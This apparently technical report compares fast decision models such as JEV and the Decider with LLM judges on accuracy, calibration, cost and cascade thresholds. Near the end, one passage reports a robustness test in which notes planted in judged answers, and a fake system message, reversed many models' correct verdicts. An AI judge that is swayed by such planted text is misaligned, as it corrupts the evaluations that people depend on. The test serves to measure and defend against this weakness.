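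Any LLM can work as a simple decision model if its token probabilities are accessible. The prompt labels the options A, B and so on, and software reads the scores the model gives each letter as the next token. The sampling formula given earlier turns these scores into probabilities, with the temperature set to 1 and only the permitted options in the sum. For example, scores of 4 for A and 2 for B give A a probability of 88%. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) used option probabilities to compare JEV with two open-weight LLMs on identical requests.

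*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes two ways to train a better decision model. The first is to train it with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. The second is to let a model reason about the training examples, then train it to give the resulting answers in a single pass.

### What TypeSafe has disclosed about JEV

The start-up TypeSafe AI released JEV in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by the company's founder, Almeida (2026), describes a new architecture, a sampler that produces all outputs in parallel, and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. JEV costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove the price isn't subsidised.

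TypeSafe hasn't published JEV's weights, size, training data or full training recipe. *Benchmarking System One Models for Time-Series Decision Making* (2026) notes that the full architecture is also undocumented. Outsiders can therefore measure what JEV does but not explain why it fails, and Li and colleagues can't rule out that its training data included benchmark items.

The table compares some of TypeSafe's claims with measurements by others.

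| TypeSafe's claim | Independent measurements |
|---|---|
| Replies take 70–500 milliseconds | Median of 150 milliseconds (Li and colleagues) or 440–480 (Jevals) |
| 40–200 times faster than comparable LLMs | 13 times faster than GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort (Li and colleagues); 28–350 times faster than three cheaper LLMs over whole test runs (Rao and Callison-Burch) |
| Calibrated probabilities | Calibration error of 1.9 points on pairs of answers (Subramanian), but 20.6 points in one of Šuppa and Kopčan's tests |
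| Similar answers for similar inputs | No verdict changed in 96 repeated requests, but 4 of 48 changed after rewording (Li and colleagues) |

Almeida also claims that JEV can't hallucinate. This is true only in the sense that it can't return an answer outside the permitted list. It can still assign a high probability to a wrong answer, as it did on the general chatbot responses described earlier.

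How much JEV saves depends on the model it replaces. In the timing test by Li and colleagues, JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 Astra cost 277 times as much. But the 800-token request priced earlier would cost 3.4 cents per 1,000 with JEV and about 10 cents with GPT-6 Luna, only about three times as much.

### The Decider and other open models

Perplexity, an AI search company, made the Decider by fine-tuning Qwen3.8 27B and released version 1.1 on 5 October 2026. Unlike JEV, it has public weights and a disclosed base model and training data. Perplexity also hosts it for $0.02 per million input tokens, less than half JEV's price.

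Li and colleagues ran 21 open decision models on the same judgments as JEV. Across RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval combined, the Decider was right on 89.0% of items and JEV on 88.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Decider led by 4 points on JudgeBench. It took a median of 84 milliseconds on its own H100, a data-centre GPU.

Much of this ability comes from the base model. Qwen3.8 27B scored 83.5% when Li and colleagues used its option probabilities without decision training. Nine trained versions of the same model scored between 85.2% and 89.0%, so training added about 2 to 6 points.

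That may explain why the category grew so quickly. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a community index of more than 170 decision models. Microsoft released its own model, Decision-1, in October (Smith, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, 2026).

### Fourteen decision models against four LLM judges

Subramanian compared 14 decision models with four LLM judges on eleven benchmarks. The table shows six of the decision models and all four judges. For pairs, accuracy is the average over both orders.

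| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 88.3% | 87.0% | 2.4 points |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 3.0 points |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7% | 88.5% | 84.0% | 6.7 points |
| JEV 1.14 | 82.3% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 1.9 points |
| Decider 1.2 | 81.1% | 87.1% | 76.3% | 3.8 points |
| Kev 4B | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% | 5.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 5.6 points |
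| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 8.7 points |

Subramanian concludes that the first five models match GPT-5.6 without reasoning, because none of the differences on five benchmarks is statistically significant. But the differences range from −6.6 to +4.3 points, and correcting for 130 comparisons makes a real gap of a few points hard to detect. The Decider may well be worse on RewardBench 2, where it is 6.4 points behind. The evidence of a match is stronger for DReX-Max and d1-ultra, which are ahead of GPT-5.6 or within a point of it on all three benchmarks in the table.

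None of the 14 decision models comes close to the reasoning judges on JudgeBench. The decision models' scores range from 66.6% to 84.6%, so the choice of model matters a lot.

JEV's accuracy of 82.3% is higher than the 78.6% that Li and colleagues measured for version 1.13. Much of the difference probably comes from averaging over both orders, which raised the older version's accuracy by 2 points on most of the same pairs.

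#### Are leaderboards a good guide?

General leaderboards seem useful for ruling out weak models but not for choosing among the best. Across 12 models, Subramanian found a correlation of 0.96 between judging accuracy and scores on the Decision Index, a leaderboard with no judging tasks. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.12 across 17 models. Subramanian's models range from one with 0.8 billion parameters, whose accuracy is close to chance, to one of the leaderboard's best. Li and colleagues' models seem to be mostly large ones near the top, where small differences in score are a poor guide to judging accuracy.

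#### Are the probabilities better?

JEV has a calibration error of 1.9 points, while the LLM judges in the comparison have errors of 3.8 to 8.7 points. But the 14 decision models vary more than the LLM judges, and four of them have errors above 9 points, so a model that returns probabilities directly won't necessarily return accurate ones.

Even a useful probability needs a suitable threshold. Subramanian tested judges on 292 expert-labeled records of web agents, where they had to decide whether each agent had completed its task. At the default threshold of 0.5, Kev 4B found 88.0% of the successes with a precision of 65.3%, while JEV found 53.3% with a precision of 87.5%. The two models ranked the records about equally well (AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90), so most of the difference comes from where the threshold falls on each model's scale.

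The default threshold of 0.5 works especially badly for rare categories. Only 19 of the records involved unintended side effects, and Kev never gave one a probability above 0.425, so it flagged none of them. A lower threshold would have flagged some, but Kev also ranked records poorly on this question, with an AUROC of 0.62.

### Grading against written criteria

In the grading study described earlier, Rao and Callison-Burch compared JEV and the Decider with three cheap LLMs on nine human-labeled datasets, for 27 comparisons per decision model.

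| Decision model | Significantly more accurate | Significantly less accurate | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Decider | 8 | 5 | 14 |

Of JEV's 19 comparisons without a significant difference, 8 were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than 5 points, and the other 11 were inconclusive. The overall pattern stayed the same when the LLMs reasoned at high effort, when they read all the criteria at once, and when more expensive models from the same companies replaced them.

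A decision model can match an LLM judge even when both are poor judges. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot replies, a program that always gave the same ratings would match the human labels 60.0% of the time. JEV matched them 48.6% of the time and the three LLMs 39.2–54.6%. Only the Decider did better than the constant ratings, at 63.1%. Decision models also repeat many of the LLMs' mistakes, so replacing an LLM with a decision model mainly saves money and time.

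The savings in the main test were large.

| Judge | Cost of all nine datasets | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.06 | 29 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about $1.80 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about $4.20 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about $20 | 16 minutes |

The LLMs cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models, whether the LLMs read one criterion at a time or all of them together. The ratios are this high partly because the LLMs reasoned and wrote an explanation for each verdict. When Subramanian asked Claude Haiku 5.5 for just a verdict and a probability, it cost only 2 to 4 times as much as Kev 4B would at JEV's price. For anyone who doesn't need explanations, an LLM set up this way is the right one to compare with a decision model.

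### Giving the cheap model a reference answer

A decision model can avoid most of the problem-solving by using Subramanian's method, described earlier. GPT-5.6 solves each question once and writes a short reference answer. The decision model then returns the probability that each response's final answer agrees with the reference, and the response with the highest probability wins.

References raised JEV's accuracy on JudgeBench from 82.3% to 91.4%. Eleven of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and the other three scored between 82.0% and 88.0%. References also made JEV much less sensitive to style. On RM-Bench, JEV was 12.9 points less accurate when the more elaborate answer was wrong than when it was right, and references reduced this gap to 0.1 points.

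The saving is largest when many responses share a question. The test mentioned earlier, with 16 responses per question, used questions with a single definite answer. Subramanian measured how often a correct response ranked first.

| Judge | Correct response ranked first | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.7% | 0.27 cents |
| JEV with a reference | 90.8% | 0.51 cents |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 91.2% | 8.27 cents |
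| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.6% | 13.08 cents |

Grading each of the 16 responses with GPT-5.6 costs about 0.52 cents, roughly the same as one reference plus all 16 checks by JEV. On JudgeBench, which has only two responses per question, Kev 4B with references cost $4.47 per 1,000 pairs at JEV's price, compared with $6.76 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

A decision model's fine-grained probabilities also help here because they rarely tie. When the LLM judges first scored the 16 responses from 1 to 6, on average 10 to 15 of them tied for the top score. Subramanian had to switch to a scale from 1 to 100 to get a fair comparison.

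References can lower accuracy when a question has no single correct answer. On RewardBench 2, which includes many such questions, adding a reference lowered JEV's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%. For instructions with exact formatting requirements, Kev 4B chose the best of four responses 28% of the time with a reference, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 50% of the time with a checklist. A reference may also be wrong, and the decision model will then tend to reject correct responses to that question. Checking a sample of references by hand before using them would catch some of these errors.

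### Where a decision model falls short

The JudgeBench results show that some questions still need a judge that can reason. Decision models also have several other weaknesses, some of which LLM judges share.

Long inputs can reduce accuracy even when they fit within a model's limit, which *What Can't Jev Decide?* gives as 32,000 tokens for JEV 1.13. Subramanian tested judges on 243 pairs of responses about texts of roughly 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. JEV 1.14 and the Decider both scored 70.8%, while GPT-5.6 scored 81.3% without reasoning. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 71.8%, so some strong LLM judges also struggle with long inputs. Kev 4B fell from 78% on the shortest texts to 44% on the longest, of which it could process only nine. Subramanian suggests selecting the relevant passages first and giving those to a smaller decision model.

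**Missing options.** The probabilities in a Choice question add up to 100% even if the correct answer isn't on the list, in which case they all go to wrong answers. Adding an option such as "none of these" lets the model reject the other options, but it may still favour a wrong one. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a finding that most models tested on medical questions struggled to recognise when the correct answer was missing.

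Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, points out that JEV gives no reasons for its verdicts, which can hide bias. When Willison asked it whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?", it rated Cupertino highest and East Palo Alto lowest. An LLM would at least generate a reason, though not necessarily the true one. With a decision model, users can ask a separate question about each criterion, or change one detail of the text and see whether the probability changes. Hundreds of these tests cost only a few cents with JEV, but they take more work than reading an explanation, and a person who wants to appeal a decision may not be able to run them.

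**Text that addresses the judge.** Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer in 300 pairs, saying it had been checked and was correct. All the judges had instructions to ignore such claims. The note reversed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts for each of the four LLM judges, and at most 4.7% for each of five decision models, including DReX-Max and the Decider. For the other nine decision models, it reversed between 16.7% (the least affected) and 49.0% (Mercury-Decide), with JEV at 23.3%. Mercury-Decide is among the five most accurate models, so a model can be accurate and still be vulnerable to such notes.

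Small LLMs can be even easier to fool. The same note reversed 77.3% of Qwen3.5 4B's correct verdicts when the model wrote them as text without reasoning.

The form of the question also affects how often verdicts are reversed. Asking JEV a checklist of questions about each answer separately reduced the share of reversed verdicts from 23.3% to 4.9%. But with the checklist, a fake system message reversed 21.7% of DReX-Max's correct verdicts, up from 5.1%. If users or other models can write the text being judged, it's worth testing the exact questions the judge will use against several kinds of planted message.

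## When does it pay to send only the uncertain cases to a stronger judge?

Sending only the uncertain cases to a stronger judge is worthwhile when the first judge is much cheaper and tends to be unsure on the items it gets wrong, and the stronger judge can get those items right. This arrangement, called a cascade, can then keep most or all of the stronger judge's accuracy at a lower cost, but it is rarely much more accurate than the stronger judge alone.

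In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) proposed this approach for generating answers. Their method, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, queries models one after another until one gives a satisfactory response. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) later applied the idea to judges in *Trust or Escalate*. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, that method sets its confidence threshold on a calibration set to guarantee agreement with humans.

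### What a cascade costs and how accurate it can be

The first judge labels every item and gives a confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the second judge labels the item without seeing the first verdict, and its own verdict counts. The average cost per item is

cost = first judge's fee + escalated share × second judge's fee

A cascade is cheaper than using the second judge for everything only if the escalated share is below 1 − (first fee / second fee). With JEV first and GPT-6 second, almost any escalated share saves money, because running JEV in both answer orders costs less than 1% of GPT-6's fee. A cheap second judge makes the possible savings much smaller. For the 800-token request priced earlier, two JEV calls cost about two thirds as much as one GPT-6 Luna verdict, so the cascade saves money only if it escalates less than a third of items.

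On escalated items, the cascade's verdict is the second judge's verdict. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the items the first judge keeps:

cascade accuracy − second judge's accuracy = share kept where only the first judge is right − share kept where only the second is right

A cascade can beat its second judge only if the first is right, and confident, on some items the second gets wrong. Li and colleagues counted the items that could meet this condition. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, GPT-6 made 24 errors, and JEV was right on 9 of them. A perfect rule for choosing between the two judges would therefore raise accuracy from GPT-6's 93.1% to 95.7%. On RewardBench's 1,500 pairs, JEV was right on 60 that GPT-6 missed, so the gain could be at most 4 percentage points.

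### A threshold fixed in advance

Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 for these two judges on 96 labelled pairs, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 others. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and the cascade used the average of the two probabilities.

| Pairs | Escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 26.7% |
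| JudgeBench (270) | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41.4% |

The escalated pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. The cascade escalated only 31.5% of pairs but cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every pair, because JudgeBench pairs are both more expensive to judge and more likely to be escalated. The figures imply that GPT-6 costs nearly three times as much on a JudgeBench pair as on a RewardBench pair.

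The cascade's 0.9-point gain over GPT-6 is statistically significant, but it may come partly from wrong labels. In the relabelling check described earlier, JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 29 RewardBench pairs. The checkers sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5, and couldn't decide on the rest. It seems safer to conclude that the cascade roughly matched GPT-6.

GPT-5.6 Sol is about as accurate as GPT-6 at half the fee, so switching to it would save almost as much as the cascade did. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge in a cascade saves more. Across RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, a cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol at a threshold of 0.9 scored 91.2%, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone, at about a third of the fee. This result is slightly optimistic because the researchers tried several thresholds on the same items.

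A cascade shortens the typical delay much more than the longest ones. When Li and colleagues ran the JEV and GPT-6 cascade live on 510 of the pairs, the median delay fell from 2.10 to 0.27 seconds. But escalated pairs go through both judges, and the slowest 5% of verdicts took at least 4.26 seconds, compared with 4.49 for GPT-6 alone.

#### A live test on new workloads

The researchers then tested the cascade on two workloads where JEV is weak: pairs from PPE, whose answers a program can check, and JudgeBench pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o. They used 100 labelled pairs from each to set a threshold (0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench), then ran the cascade on the rest.

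| Pairs | Escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (400) | 67.8% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench, Claude answers (170) | 89.4% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91.0% |
| Both (570) | 74.2% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 75.5% |

The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy on both workloads but cost only a quarter less, and the median delay hardly changed. On the JudgeBench pairs it saved 9%, which may not justify running a second system.

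A threshold of 0.9 would have cut the fee to 62% of GPT-6's and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. At GPT-6's fee of $16.60 per 1,000 pairs, the stricter thresholds cost about 43 cents for each error they avoided. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so the true cost per avoided error is uncertain.

### Choosing the threshold from about 100 labelled items

The right threshold depends on the task and on both judges, so it has to come from labelled items like the ones the cascade will process. The procedure that Li and colleagues recommend has three steps:

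1. Run both judges on about 100 labelled items.
2. Simulate the cascade at several thresholds. At each one, score an item −1 if the cascade is wrong and the second judge is right, +1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise.
3. Take the lowest threshold at which the loss stays within a tolerance, such as two points.

The simplest version of step 3 uses the average score, or point estimate. A more cautious version uses a lower confidence bound:

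lower bound = average − 1.645 × standard deviation / √(number of items)

The table shows how the two versions differ on the 100 PPE pairs.

| Threshold | Pairs kept by JEV | Average change | Lower bound | Acceptable at a two-point tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 54% | −4.0 points | −7.2 points | no |
| 0.9 | 38% | −2.0 points | −4.3 points | by the point estimate only |
| 0.95 | 24% | 0 | 0 | yes |

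At a threshold of 0.9, JEV was confidently wrong on two pairs that GPT-6 got right. With two errors in 100, the true loss could still be four points, so this threshold fails the lower-bound test.

The point estimate is risky because the procedure picks the lowest threshold that seems acceptable, and some thresholds seem acceptable only by luck. Li and colleagues simulated this by drawing labelled samples from RewardBench and JudgeBench 2,000 times. With 96 labels, the threshold chosen by the point estimate lost more than two points on the remaining pairs in 44% of draws. Using the lower bound reduced this to 5% of draws, and using a separate lower-bound threshold for each benchmark reduced it to 0.6%. However, the lower bound raised the median fee from 9% of GPT-6's to 42% with a single threshold and 34% with separate ones.

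The same study contains a real example of this risk. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the point estimate on the 96 labelled pairs gave a threshold of 0.7. On new pairs, the cascade gained 0.8 points of accuracy on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, where it escalated only 28.5% of pairs. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench. Accuracy over all 1,610 pairs fell by just 0.1 points, so the failure on JudgeBench is not visible in the combined result.

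The lower bound is unreliable when the cascade loses no items in the sample, because the standard deviation and the estimated loss are then both zero, as at 0.95 in the table. Zero losses in 100 items is still compatible with a true loss rate of about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence would take about 150 items without a loss.

The savings from a cascade also have to cover the cost of the labels. At $1 each, the 200 labels in the live test would cost $200. The cascade saved about $4.10 per 1,000 pairs, so it would recover that cost after roughly 49,000 pairs.

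### How good does the first judge have to be?

An inexpensive first judge needs to be confident often enough to save money and reliable when it is confident. Li and colleagues tried other inexpensive models in front of GPT-6, using the point estimate to set each threshold. GPT-4.1 mini was confident so rarely on JudgeBench that the cascade kept only 8% of its verdicts and cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone. With Gemini 3 Flash, the cascade kept 80% of the verdicts but lost 4.4 points of accuracy.

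Subramanian found a similar contrast when the second judge was Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before answering. He set each threshold on 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

| First judge | Benchmark | First judge alone | Escalated | Cascade | Opus 5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1.2 | LLMBar | 90.0% | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| JEV 1.14 | LLMBar | 87.5% | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
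| Kev 4B | LLMBar | 78.2% | 80% | 91.0% | 91.7% |
| Decider 1.2 | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| JEV 1.14 | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| JEV 1.14 | RewardBench 2 | 82.0% | 0% | 82.0% | 90.5% |

With the Decider as the first judge, the cascade matched Opus on LLMBar at 21% of Opus's cost. But the Decider alone was only 1.7 points behind Opus, or about five of the roughly 290 test pairs, so there was little left to correct. With Kev 4B, the weakest first judge, the cascade had to escalate 80% of pairs to get a similar result.

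The last row shows another threshold that failed on new items. The 78 items used to set it were easier than the test items, and JEV did well enough on them that escalation seemed unnecessary. The cascade therefore escalated nothing and finished 8.5 points below Opus. As in the GPT-5.6 Sol case, the threshold came from a point estimate.

The first judge's confidence can also be a poor guide to its errors on a particular kind of item. On RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer is more elaborate, the cascade from JEV to GPT-6 would score 89.1% at a confidence threshold of 0.9, compared with 90.1% for GPT-6 alone. The cascade would need a threshold of 0.99 to match GPT-6, and would then send it 76% of pairs.

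### Why cascades gained so little on written criteria

Rao and Callison-Burch are more pessimistic about cascades. They simulated cascades from JEV or the Decider to cheap LLM judges on their nine human-labelled datasets. Even with ideal thresholds, chosen on the same items used for scoring, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. In the main test, they chose thresholds on one half of the data and scored the cascades on the other half. Cascades starting with JEV then did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine datasets.

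These results conflict less with the others than they seem to. The JEV and GPT-6 cascade beat GPT-6 alone by only 0.9 points, and Subramanian's cascades never beat Opus. Rao and Callison-Burch also use a baseline that is harder to beat, because their best single judge could be the first judge itself or the same decision model with a differently framed question. In all three studies, cascades mainly save money. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main test, a cascade starting with JEV could match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on seven of the nine datasets.

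The main difference is how much better the second judge is than the first. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 and Opus are far ahead of the decision models, so a cascade can make large gains over its first judge. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the cheap LLMs were often no better than JEV, and replacing them with higher-tier models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't help much. The largest gain over the best judge from either tier was 1.7 points.

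How much a stronger model helps depends on the task. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 can supply the reasoning that JEV lacks, and it correctly judged 60 of the 75 items that JEV got wrong. A stronger model helped little on the rating tasks, probably because it and JEV lack the same unwritten conventions. On the ELLIPSE essays, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on only 9.4% of the ratings that the Decider got wrong, so sending it the uncertain essays would mostly replace one wrong rating with another.

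Shared errors are also hardest to catch when the first judge is confident. Among JEV's most confident errors on the rating datasets, the LLMs gave the same wrong answer 81–93% of the time, depending on the dataset. A cascade would keep JEV's verdict on these items. Raising the confidence threshold to send them to the second judge wouldn't help much, since it would usually make the same mistake.

It's therefore worth checking how many of the first judge's errors the second one corrects on the same 100 labelled items. If it corrects few, clearer instructions or fine-tuning will probably help more than escalation.

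### Deciding before the first verdict

A cascade always runs the first judge, even on items that obviously need the second. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with RACER, a router that uses the question and both answers to choose a judge before either judge has given a verdict. RACER is a small neural network that decides whether a Qwen3 model should reason or answer immediately. It is trained to maximise accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget.

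On items similar to its training data, RACER matched or exceeded the accuracy of reasoning on every item, at about half the cost. But it needed about 40,000 labelled pairs for training, whereas a cascade threshold needs about 100.

A router can also overspend when the mix of items changes. In one experiment, reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as an immediate verdict on the training items and 4.7 times as much on the new ones. RACER guards against this by giving more weight to expensive examples during training. A version that used only this safeguard stayed within budget on the new items but was less accurate than the version without it. A cascade has the same problem, because its cost rises whenever the first judge becomes less confident.

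### Rare categories and unequal costs

None of these experiments tested a cascade on a rare category, which would require a different procedure for choosing the threshold. Suppose 1% of messages are unsafe and the second judge is perfect. A cascade that labelled every message safe would miss every unsafe one but lose only one point of accuracy, which is within the two-point tolerance. The tolerance should therefore apply to sensitivity and specificity separately. The labelled sample would also need far more unsafe messages than a random 100 would contain.

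A single confidence threshold also treats both kinds of error as equally costly. Li and colleagues point out that, if the costs are known, the threshold should depend on the cost of a wrong verdict relative to the cost of escalating. If the second judge is always right and p is the first judge's calibrated probability that a message is unsafe, the cheapest rule is:

- keep "safe" if p × cost of a missed case is less than the second judge's fee
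- keep "unsafe" if (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm is less than the second judge's fee

If a missed unsafe message costs $10, a false alarm costs $1, and a second verdict costs 0.6 cents, the cascade should escalate every message whose probability of being unsafe is between 0.06% and 99.4%. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would pass a message with an 8% probability of being unsafe, which saves 0.6 cents at an expected cost of 80 cents. Few judges are calibrated well enough to distinguish 0.06% from 0.6%, so the lower limit has to be set using labelled data.

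A simpler arrangement is to escalate everything the first judge flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the first judge flags 95 of the 100 unsafe messages and 495 safe ones, so the second judge processes only 5.9% of the messages. If the second judge has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity on these messages, about 90 unsafe and 5 safe messages remain flagged, and precision rises from 16% to 95%. The 5 unsafe messages that the first judge passed are still missed. Lowering the first judge's threshold would catch some of them but escalate more safe messages.

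This calculation assumes the second judge is as accurate on the flagged messages as on ordinary ones. If the second judge also flags half of the first judge's false alarms, about 248 safe messages remain flagged and precision is only 27%. The second judge therefore needs testing on messages the first judge has flagged, because a random sample would overstate its specificity in the cascade.
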